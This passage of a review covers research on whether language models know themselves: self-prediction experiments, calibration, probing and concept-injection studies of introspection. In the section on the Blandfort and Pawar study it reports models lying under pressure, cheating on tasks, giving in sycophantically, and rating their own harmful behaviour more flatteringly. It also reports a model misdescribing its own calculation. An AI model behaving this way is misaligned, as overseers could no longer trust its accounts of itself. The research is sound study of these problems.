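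Each puzzle had one true ending and one false one. The researchers measured which ending a model assigned a higher probability and also asked models whether each finished sentence was true. Guessing would score 50%. Online workers scored 89–93%. GPT-4 scored 59–66%, depending on the scoring method, and the other models were close to chance.

Thrush and colleagues tested whether self-reference caused the difficulty by rewriting 95 of the puzzles so that one sentence described another. They changed "this sentence" to "the following sentence" and put the original sentence underneath. The rewritten puzzles require the same counting, spelling and grammar but no self-reference. GPT-4 scored between 1 and 12 points higher on them, and only the largest of the five differences was clearly more than chance. It still did badly, so most of its trouble probably came from skills like counting words.

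These scores date from January 2024. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which discusses research on language about language, still lists understanding such sentences as a question to study. Newer models rarely miscount letters, so they would probably do much better. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can understand formal self-reference. "This sentence" refers to a sentence, not to the model reading it, and a person can solve the puzzle without learning anything about herself.

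### Testing for privileged access with two models

The man who keeps no biscuits in the house may know no more about his habits than his wife does. To find out, we could give her all the evidence he has and see which of them predicts him better. The main test of privileged access does this with two language models, A and B:

1. The researchers record how A responds to many prompts. For example, they might note whether it recommends a short-term or a long-term option.
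2. They train A on part of this record to predict such facts about its own response from the prompt alone.
3. They train B on the same record of A's behaviour.
4. They ask both models what A would do with new prompts.
5. If A predicts itself better than B does, A seems to have information about itself that B could not get from the record.

Felix Binder and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, and the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Llama 3 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour. The researchers ruled out the explanation that GPT-4o had seen too few training examples. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, it still predicted itself well, so it was probably not just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

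*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tried the test on more varied questions. An automated system looked for strange behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining the function `randomNum(max, min)` and said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed them `a` and `b`.

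The researchers turned each such experiment into a yes-or-no question for the model, such as whether renaming the parameters would change its description. Training on these questions helped a great deal, even on a kind of problem it had not targeted. In this problem, a user describes a dispute and gives an opinion on who is to blame. The model gives its verdict and is then asked whether the verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of the cases where it had not.

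But the improvement did not seem to come from privileged access. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B took turns as A and B, with about 24,000 training examples each time, and B always predicted A as well as A predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as either, although it had not been trained on A's behaviour and could only read the conversation.

Other results with this design are mixed too. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2026) found a self-advantage with the same pair of models on a narrower task: saying whether a hint planted in the prompt changed the model's answer. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage on a hint task with a different pair. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, both models may first have to learn A's general habits, which takes longer when the questions are varied, and A may gain an advantage only after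 that.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

B may also lose because its training differs from A's, even if A has no special access to its own workings. For example, Llama might predict its own behavior well because its general tendencies suit the task, while GPT-4o's different training gets in the way.

Song and colleagues raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) and used a stricter comparison on 21 openly available models, without training them for the task. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can measure whether it assigns a higher probability to "the keys are on the table" than to "the keys is on the table", then ask it which sentence is grammatical. If the model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly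 identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

Comparing two nearly identical models is a demanding test. The models know nearly the same things, so even one with some access to its own states would have little chance to show it.

Sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token, is an example from outside grammar. The software applies it after the network has computed the probabilities, so the network does not receive its value. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature. They consider this a minimal example of introspection, but they do not consider a model's description of how it had produced a piece of creative writing to be one.

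A model can infer its temperature from its own text, since erratic writing suggests a high setting. Anyone else who reads the text can make the same inference, so it involves no privileged access. In work on this case, Song and colleagues proposed that a report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. According to Singh and colleagues, Song's team also showed that apparent successes can fail this test. Comșa and Shanahan are still free to use a weaker definition of introspection.

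### Reporting habits learned in training

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features, which an outsider couldn't guess from general knowledge. For example, a model might learn to give ceiling height three times as much weight as distance to the station when rating flats. Singh and colleagues report that the models described their weights accurately and that the study had strong controls against guessing from the input.

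This is good evidence that models can learn facts about themselves that nobody told them in words. Song and colleagues' paper on grammar cites research with a less technical example, in which models trained to write insecure code could then say that the code they write is insecure.

But a model could store such a fact during training and retrieve it later, just as someone who knows she always votes for the same party can say so without watching herself vote. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models' reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

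*Me, Myself, and π* describes a small experiment that shows how ordinary training could produce this knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its replies with certain randomly chosen words. This training also taught the model to say, when asked, what its first or second word was likely to be, even though the training contained no such questions.

### Predicting oneself without special training

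The main experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* used models as their developers had released them, and had them answer without chain of thought. This prevented them from writing out a response and then reading off the answer. There were four tasks:

- Predict a particular word, somewhere in the first ten, of one's own response to a prompt.
- Predict which side one would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it.
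- Work out which of five versions of a question led to a given response of one's own.
- Write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of oneself can guess.

The researchers chose tasks on which models respond differently, so that a model could not predict another just by imagining its own response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021; if there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty). The clues were not informative, because nearly every model scored above 90% on them.

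In Binder and colleagues' design, B was first trained on A's behaviour, which made its task easier. Here the other models had no such training, so part of the self-advantage could come from familiarity. A model might recognise its own style in a response without any information about its current state.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would decide about a dilemma after reasoning, its quick predictions were much closer to its later decisions than its quick answers to the dilemmas were. The researchers take this as proof that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But they also suggest that being asked for a prediction makes a model consider the dilemma more broadly, as it would when reasoning. If so, GPT-5.2 may have thought harder about the dilemma without learning anything about itself.

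### Comparing self-knowledge with knowledge of AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model's account of its behaviour is about that model. Their nine tests covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, making biased decisions and cheating on tasks. One test of sycophancy measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They recorded a separate rate for each subject in a large collection of exam questions, and a good prediction had to identify the subjects in which the model gives in more often.

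They tested twelve model entries from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Every prediction received a correlation score, where 1 means that the predicted rates rise and fall exactly with the real ones and 0 means that they are no guide at all. These are the averages over all nine tests:

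| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation; the model predicts itself | 0.04 |
| The same description; the model predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.16 |
| The model's own record in other situations; the model predicts itself | 0.19 |
| The same record; a different model makes the prediction | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions; the model predicts itself | 0.24 |
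| The exact test questions; the model predicts AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions; other models predict themselves | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

The last row shows an outside view, which uses no answers from the model in question. It did more than twice as well as the best answers models gave when asked directly for their own rates. Models' predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 for other models, 0.27 for their own).

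A low score means little if there was nothing particular to know about a model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to the model:

specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the specific share is about 0.56. The measured share was about 0.04 for success on exam questions, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. It was about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, where models differ much more.

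Models also predicted their own behaviour poorly on the policy tests, but they saw only the start of each task, and long interactions are hard to predict. The test of biased decisions is fairer because each model saw everything that defined the situation, and much of the behaviour was specific to the model. Even so, models' predictions about themselves scored 0.26, the same as their predictions about AI agents in general.

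When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little information to the outside view, which is a small sign of self-knowledge. The researchers caution that reading the questions well could also explain this.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. When models had not seen the exact questions, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher exam scores for themselves.

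The three leading models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved the kind of prediction it had practised, but it also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing its earlier behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by adding a penalty that kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve.

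### Knowing when an answer will be wrong

The form of self-knowledge most obviously connected to reasoning failures is knowing when one is likely to be wrong. A common measure of it is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is not enough for self-monitoring, because a model that gets 80% of its answers right could assign 80% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't use those confidence levels to decide which answers to check.

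Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, measure what a model knows about itself with a "skill" score. This is the model's score minus the score of a simple predictor based only on the model's overall behavior, not on the particular case. If a model changes its answer in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change, but its skill is zero. Their benchmark has nine kinds of question, including how likely the model is to answer a problem correctly and how confident it was in an earlier answer.

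The 18 models tested had some skill at predicting their own behavior but were far from perfect, and the strongest models were not always the best at it. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly solved a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Yet both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

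Claude Opus 4.7 made a different kind of mistake when predicting how it would solve a programming problem. It gave a 92% probability that its code would use one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five programs did. In its reasoning, it had dismissed the alternative method as uncommon. Its prediction seems to be based more on how programmers usually solve the problem than on observing its own habits.

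Training improved these predictions in three families of models, and the improvement partly carried over to kinds of questions left out of the training. Tests across models again found no consistent evidence that the improvement came from privileged access.

Blandfort and Pawar's exam test also bears on whether models know what they will get wrong. Given only a description, models could hardly predict which subjects they would do well in (0.06). They predicted moderately well when given the exact questions (0.43), and about as well when asked about AI agents in general (0.40). The other models' actual results predicted a model's performance much better (0.83).

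General knowledge could be enough for self-monitoring, without privileged access to one's own mind. A student who knows that everyone finds long division hard has a good reason to check her long division, even if she has no special insight into her own thinking. But models' judgments of what is hard were much less accurate than the best available guide to difficulty, so they would often check the wrong answers.

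Some self-monitoring happens through action. *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* describes a grid world in which the player must reach a goal without knowing which of several figures it controls. People first make a move to see which figure responds, then head for the goal. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 did this almost as efficiently as possible, but o4-mini, another reasoning model, did not. So a model can learn something important about its own situation from outside evidence, though extra reasoning doesn't always help.

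Premise 5 requires that poor self-knowledge cause reasoning failures, and none of these experiments shows that it does. GPT-5.5 failed to predict that a misleading statement would change its answer, but predicting this correctly might not have prevented the change. The results also don't cover the newest models, which came after the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

### Why the results conflict

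The studies disagree partly because they ask different things and make different comparisons:

| Study | What the model predicted | Trained for the task? | Compared with | Self-advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Its response to a given prompt | Yes | A second model trained on the same record | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change its behaviour | Yes | A second model trained on the same record | No |
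| Song and colleagues | Its own knowledge of grammar | No | A nearly identical model | No |
| *Me, Myself, and π* | Its words, decisions and reactions to clues | No | Other models with no record to study | Yes |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in a certain way | Mostly not | Other models, and questions about AI in general | Hardly any |

How well a model can predict its own behavior seems to depend on the kind of prediction. Binder and colleagues ask about a single response, and a model can get information about that response by starting to work it out. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model cannot do the same for how often it gives in to users across a whole subject, because no single pass through the network contains that rate.

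Karvonen and colleagues' questions fall somewhere in between. They ask whether an edit to the prompt would have changed the model's answer, which requires comparing the answer it gave with the one it would have given to the edited prompt. Starting to work out the original answer doesn't provide the answer to the edited prompt.

Training can give a model a new way to report information it already had, so Binder and colleagues' results show what models can learn to report, not what an ordinary model reports when a user asks. Karvonen and colleagues found that training doesn't guarantee a self-advantage.

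The controls also differ in strength. An untrained outsider is fairly easy to beat, while a near twin or a good average of other models' behaviour is much harder. The positive result in *Me, Myself, and π* would be more convincing if the other models had been able to study the target first. By contrast, the outside view in *Strangers to Themselves* uses measurements that the model never sees, so losing to it doesn't show that the model lacks privileged access. The comparison with questions about AI in general is therefore more informative.

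### What behaviour alone cannot separate

Suppose a model warns that it will probably get a long multiplication wrong, and then does. The same warning could have come about in at least three ways. The model might have learned in training that it often fails at long multiplication. It might have inferred that it would probably fail because many language models have trouble with long calculations. Or it might have live access, meaning that something in its current state indicates uncertainty and the warning depends on that state.

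Experiments can make some of these routes less likely. If a model predicts itself no better than it predicts AI in general, inference is probably enough to explain its answers. If its decision weights are random, the model can't infer them, but it could still rely on stored facts about them. Changing a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict itself makes stored facts less useful, which is why Binder and colleagues' result is the best behavioural evidence here for live access. Even so, the further training could have changed the stored facts along with the behaviour, as seems to have happened when Qwen3-8B learned to predict its first words.

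The distinction is not clear-cut in people either. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical view that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If that view is right, a model that inferred its weaknesses from general knowledge would be doing the same kind of thing people do, though it might do it less well.

Introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation as well as live access. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to examine or alter the network's internal activity, for instance by inserting a concept and asking the model whether it detects anything.

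## Evidence from inside the models

When a model warns that it will get a long multiplication wrong, the warning alone doesn't show what produced it, but the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) may. Researchers with access to a model can read and change any activation, which no psychologist can do with a person. The same methods help with analogies, because similar scores can result from different ways of reaching an answer.

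### Reading, swapping and adding activations

Probing tests what information a model's activations contain. To find out whether a layer represents the tense of a sentence, researchers record the layer's activations for many sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell past from present. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, so it can't do much computation of its own. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense in an easily readable form.

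The model may never use that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to know her age. Researchers catalogued many such findings between 2016 and 2019. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say we should be careful about what we conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

Patching tests whether a model uses information carried in its activations. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". Researchers copy some activations from the Italian run into the French run. If the answer changes to "Rome", those activations help determine the answer. But activations carry many kinds of information at once, and patching copies all of them, so further tests are needed to show which kind mattered.

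Concept injection adds something to a run. To get a pattern for "bread", researchers record activations while the model processes a prompt about bread and subtract those from a neutral prompt. They then add the result to a layer's activations during an unrelated conversation:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the layer's original activations, *v* is the pattern for the concept, and *α* sets the strength. The researchers know what they added, so they can check whether the model reports it correctly. The model can't have learned in training that someone would inject "bread" on this occasion, and nothing in the prompt reveals it. A correct report is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on the model's current state. It doesn't show how that state led to the report, and models don't encounter such injections in ordinary use.

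### How models represent relations

*The Curious Case of Analogies* examines how three models with 7 to 14 billion weights complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". The researchers kept only analogies where the model could name both authors when asked directly but could not complete the analogy with the first pair removed. The failures therefore could not be due to the model not knowing who wrote the books, and the model could not succeed just by associating *1984* with Orwell.

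They first blocked the flow of information from earlier words to the end of the prompt. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers substantially hurt performance, so the activations at those positions carry information the model needs.

To find out what the activations contained, the researchers copied them into another prompt, which led the model to put their content into words. When the model had solved the analogy, it often named the right relation, such as "author of". When it had failed, it still produced correct facts about the people and books but named the relation much less often. The second prompt also included the other half of the pair, but if the model had worked out the relation while processing that prompt, it should have named it about as often for the failed analogies, since it still had the facts about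 both halves.

The models therefore represent relations, but when they fail, the relation is often missing. To test whether better information would help, the researchers replaced the first pair in failed analogies with a pair that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. This fixed 32–38% of the failures they tried it on, depending on the model. For the remaining failures, they copied activations from the second term ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy. This fixed 26–38% of them.

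The second repair suggests that these models sometimes extract a relation and then fail to apply it to the new case. People, by contrast, tend to struggle to find the relation but apply it easily once they have it. The repair rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best combination of layers for each model. Even so, the two repairs together left 38–50% of the failures unexplained.

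The study also looked at stories. In one of the models, a linear probe on the middle layers told an analogous pair of stories from a superficially similar pair about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then matched words between stories by the similarity of their activations. In one pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", much like the one-to-one mapping in Gentner's theory. When the model chose the right story, that story's words usually matched the original's better than the distractor's did. When it chose wrongly, this advantage shrank or reversed. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't change the matches to see whether the model's choice changed too.

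### A probe that may have measured distance

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested small Llama 3 models on 80 Latin sermons by Augustine. The task was to rank phrases with parallel structure, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die", above other phrases from the same sermon. A probe of the smallest model's activations scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but the same model scored 0.18 when asked in words.

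The gap between the probe's score and the model's score when answering in words may have little to do with knowledge of parallels, although the title suggests that the model knew the answer and couldn't express it. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and ranking them by distance alone scored 0.98, better than the probe. The probe could have used position because the activations came from whole sermons, whereas the model that answered in words was given shuffled phrases and couldn't use it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.9 on the shuffled phrases, so a capable model can recognise the parallels without knowing their positions.

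The researchers also used stories that illustrate the same proverb in different settings. The Llama models scored poorly, at about 0.35, whether probed or asked. When asked, they ranked a parallel story above an unrelated one less than half the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude scored about 0.82.

The apparent conflict with the 83% in *The Curious Case of Analogies* may come from a difference between the tests. In that study, the model processed both stories together and could compare them. McGovern and colleagues recorded activations for each story separately, so the model had no chance to detect an analogy and only the probe could compare the stories.

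### Parallelograms and symbols

An old theory treats words as points in space and a relation as an arrow between two of them. If the arrow from "king" to "queen" is the same as the arrow from "man" to "woman", the four words form a parallelogram. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", a solver takes the arrow from A to B and starts it at C:

*D* = *C* + (*B* − *A*)

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They plotted the answers in GloVe, a separate map of word meanings based on which words occur near each other. The models' answers fitted parallelograms better than people's did, and human judges gave higher ratings to answers that fitted better.

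The activations of four open models show little evidence that the models use such arrows internally. Parallelograms in GloVe predicted the ratings at least twice as strongly as parallelograms in the models' activations. A model's answers may fit a parallelogram even if the model doesn't compute one, much as a thrown ball follows a curve we can describe with an equation that the ball doesn't solve.

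Other research has found activation patterns that are closer to symbols, in that they stand for an operation and not for any particular word. When a prompt gives pairs such as hot and cold, or tall and short, a compact pattern reflects the operation the pairs share, "give the opposite". Researchers call such patterns function vectors. The earlier study of letter strings in two small models likewise describes a "latent symbolic circuit", which examples in the prompt strengthen. But *The Curious Case of Analogies* points out that most research on function vectors has used simple tasks and focused on detecting the vectors. It is not known whether models rely on them to compare whole stories.

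### Can a model report an injected thought?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used concept injection to test introspection. He told Claude models that he might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected any. In one example, he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. Without the injection, it said it detected nothing.

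When researchers injected a concept at a suitable layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they almost never reported an injection when there was none. Some other Claude models also succeeded, but less often.

A model with "bread" injected into its activations may soon start writing about bread and then infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could. Opus 4.1 reported an injection before its text contained a clue, so the report must have depended on its activations. This is stronger evidence of privileged access than the self-prediction experiments could provide.

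It is less clear that the model represented its own state as a state. Lindsey imagines a researcher who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about" as usual and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself before finishing it. Lindsey therefore asked whether the models noticed an injected thought, because answering yes requires more than saying the injected word. He considers this evidence indirect and says he did not directly demonstrate that the models represent their own states.

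Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday self-monitoring, as when someone says "turn left, sorry, right" after comparing what they said with what they meant. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into the activations from just before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word.

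Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail at introspection. His tests also suggest that more than one mechanism is involved, because sensitivity to "bread" peaked in an earlier layer than sensitivity to injected thoughts. A model could therefore be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

### Testing for privileged access

Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and second-order computation for strong introspection, and they tested prominent claims against each condition.

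To test for privileged access, researchers re-examined a study in which Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby "I loved her when she cried". The original researchers had sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's activations. They then showed the model some labeled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which looked like introspection because the labels came from its activations.

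However, a label that comes from activations may still be easy to guess from the words. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. These input-only classifiers did as well as the model or better, so the task didn't require access to the later layers.

They also broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the descriptions by training a probe on randomly shuffled labels and sorting the descriptions by its output. The new groups still reflected a real pattern in the activations, which a model with good enough access to them could have used. But the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

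Another study asked models about conflicts between facts they had learned and the contents of a prompt. For example, a model might have learned that Paris is the capital of France, but the prompt gives Rome as the capital. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly each answer was present in its layers. Models were right 42–54% of the time. Classifiers given only "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that created the conflict, were right 50–57% of the time.

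These controls show that the original tests could not establish privileged access. They don't show that the models lack it.

### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

Concept injection tests privileged access, as Singh and colleagues accept, but they object to treating it as a test of second-order computation. Lindsey's experiment had only normal runs and injected runs, so "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true in exactly the same cases. A model could therefore answer correctly by detecting anything unusual.

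They therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt insisted that the model was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every response. This creates an unusual situation without directly changing the activations. They tested five open models, and the results for three of them show how much the models varied. The table gives the share of trials in which each model reported an injection when its only other option was to say that nothing had happened.

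| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma made no false alarms and detected some injections, so it would look introspective without the last column. But it was more than four times as likely to report an injection when the researchers had only given it a strange ("gaslight") prompt as when they had actually injected something. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also often mistook gaslight prompts for injections. Only Qwen2.5 72B rarely made this mistake, but it never detected a real injection.

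Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, because a model representing "bread" might otherwise have had no better option than "injection". The models still could not reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B reported an injection after 40% of real injections and a manipulated prompt after 38%. In gaslight trials it reported an injection only 17% of the time, so it was somewhat sensitive to the difference. But it also blamed the prompt less often in those trials (28%) than after real injections. It seems to have registered injections as more abnormal without being able to identify what was wrong.

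A person may notice a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it that morning or just remembered it. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. Conversely, a simple detector of some side effect of injection might pass the three-way test without representing the model's states as states. Singh and colleagues' result shows that Lindsey's kind of test cannot establish strong introspection, but it doesn't show that models lack it. They also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

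### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined what information models have about an injection once they detect it. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's best rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the runs without an injection, but there were only 30 such runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

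When Qwen and Llama guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, and made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses. A model with a vague impression of the concept might instead mistake a violin for a cello.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is by other means. To check this, they put the injected word in the model's previous reply as a hint. The hint raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11. Without an injection, the hint caused no false alarms. In another test, they stopped the injection just before the model began its answer, and the model named the concept far less often. The injection itself may therefore have pushed the model to say the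 word in some of its correct answers, as in Lindsey's example of "love".

Some of the detection may also come from a general tendency to say yes when something is wrong. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had. The researchers found some settings where the effect was larger than this bias could explain, but a single detection rate without control questions like these is weak evidence that a model can detect injections.

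*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that some information about an injected concept reaches a model's answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to choose which of nine concepts researchers had injected earlier. Its choices contained 0.5 to 1.7 bits of information about the right answer, while perfect choices among nine equally likely concepts would contain about 3.2. Choosing from a list may reveal a weak influence that is hidden when models guess freely and default to "apple". In the paper's explanation, the injected pattern persists and later processing reads it like any other information, which doesn't require second-order computation. Lederman and Mahowald add that this kind of test doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from becoming more likely to say it.

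Models may also detect more than they report. Even when Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in normal runs, and later layers then suppressed that signal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also concludes that models' default answers understate their ability. In an experiment it cites, a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% on concepts the model had not trained on. Models can therefore learn the skill, but the training may have created a new detector rather than revealed an existing one. Singh and colleagues cite the paper as a first step towards finding a separate second-order process inside a model, the kind of evidence their stricter condition requires.

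### Controlling an internal state

Self-monitoring also involves control. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from brain research in which participants try to make a circle on a screen grow, without knowing that its size depends on a pattern in their brain activity. With practice, participants can learn to change the pattern.

The language models had to repeat the same sentence 50 times and received a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt. The score came from a probe of their activations, such as one for positive feeling. Since the words had to stay the same, a model could raise its score only by changing its internal state. The researchers sometimes reversed or randomized the score to check that any change was a response to the feedback.

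In 45 of 120 comparisons, the models' final states or their descriptions of the sentence differed in the direction that the score rewarded. This is far more than chance would produce, but the effects were small and depended heavily on the model and the kind of sentence. Most of the positive results came from the test of positive feeling, and these may have arisen without any attempt at control. The probe's reading drifted upwards over time whatever the feedback, so the model's marks improved when the score rewarded positive feeling and worsened when the researchers reversed the score. Good marks may themselves make a conversation more positive.

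### When a decision and a report share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* whether a model's account of a decision comes from whatever produced the decision. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to features like noise and price. The training data included the characters' choices but not these weights.

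The model learned to choose according to the intended weights long before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences in its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its actual choices. By step 3,000, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, even though nobody had trained the model to describe the weights.

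When the researchers removed parts of what the model had learned, they found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. Perhaps the information has to appear early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it. A second experiment supports this explanation, because a smaller model described its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

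They then used a faster method related to patching to estimate how much each part of the learned changes contributed to choosing and to describing. The contributions to the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 accurate models, compared with 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports came from the same source as the decisions, and the method can detect this without anyone reading the reports.

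But all 32 accurate models were built on the later version of the original model and all 32 inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some other difference between the two versions could have contributed. Even if the decisions and reports share a source, that doesn't require second-order computation. A shop assistant can use the same label to charge a customer and to answer her question about the price, without observing his own thinking. The model was also describing Gregor Samsa's preferences rather than its own.

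### Plausible explanations that are wrong

A different result from Anthropic shows that a model's report of a computation can be wrong when the two have separate sources. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Its training data had described that method many times, but the model hadn't used it. Lindsey cites this research as evidence that models can misdescribe their own calculations.

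People do much the same. In an experiment the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost none accepted that position could have influenced them. Like Claude, they gave a reason that sounded sensible given how such decisions usually work. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means filling a gap with a plausible story without realising it is made up.

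On Nisbett and Wilson's account, as Lederman and Mahowald describe it, people can detect that something unusual is happening in their minds but make up the details afterwards. Lederman and Mahowald see the same pattern in their own results. A model that correctly reports an injection and then says "apple" may have detected the injection but made up the word.

The parallel weakens the Hacker News argument. If people confabulate about their own reasoning and still have general intelligence, then general intelligence doesn't require accurate reports of how one thinks. Claude's false account of how it added the numbers also doesn't explain any reasoning failure, since its answer was right.

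### Which ability has stronger evidence?

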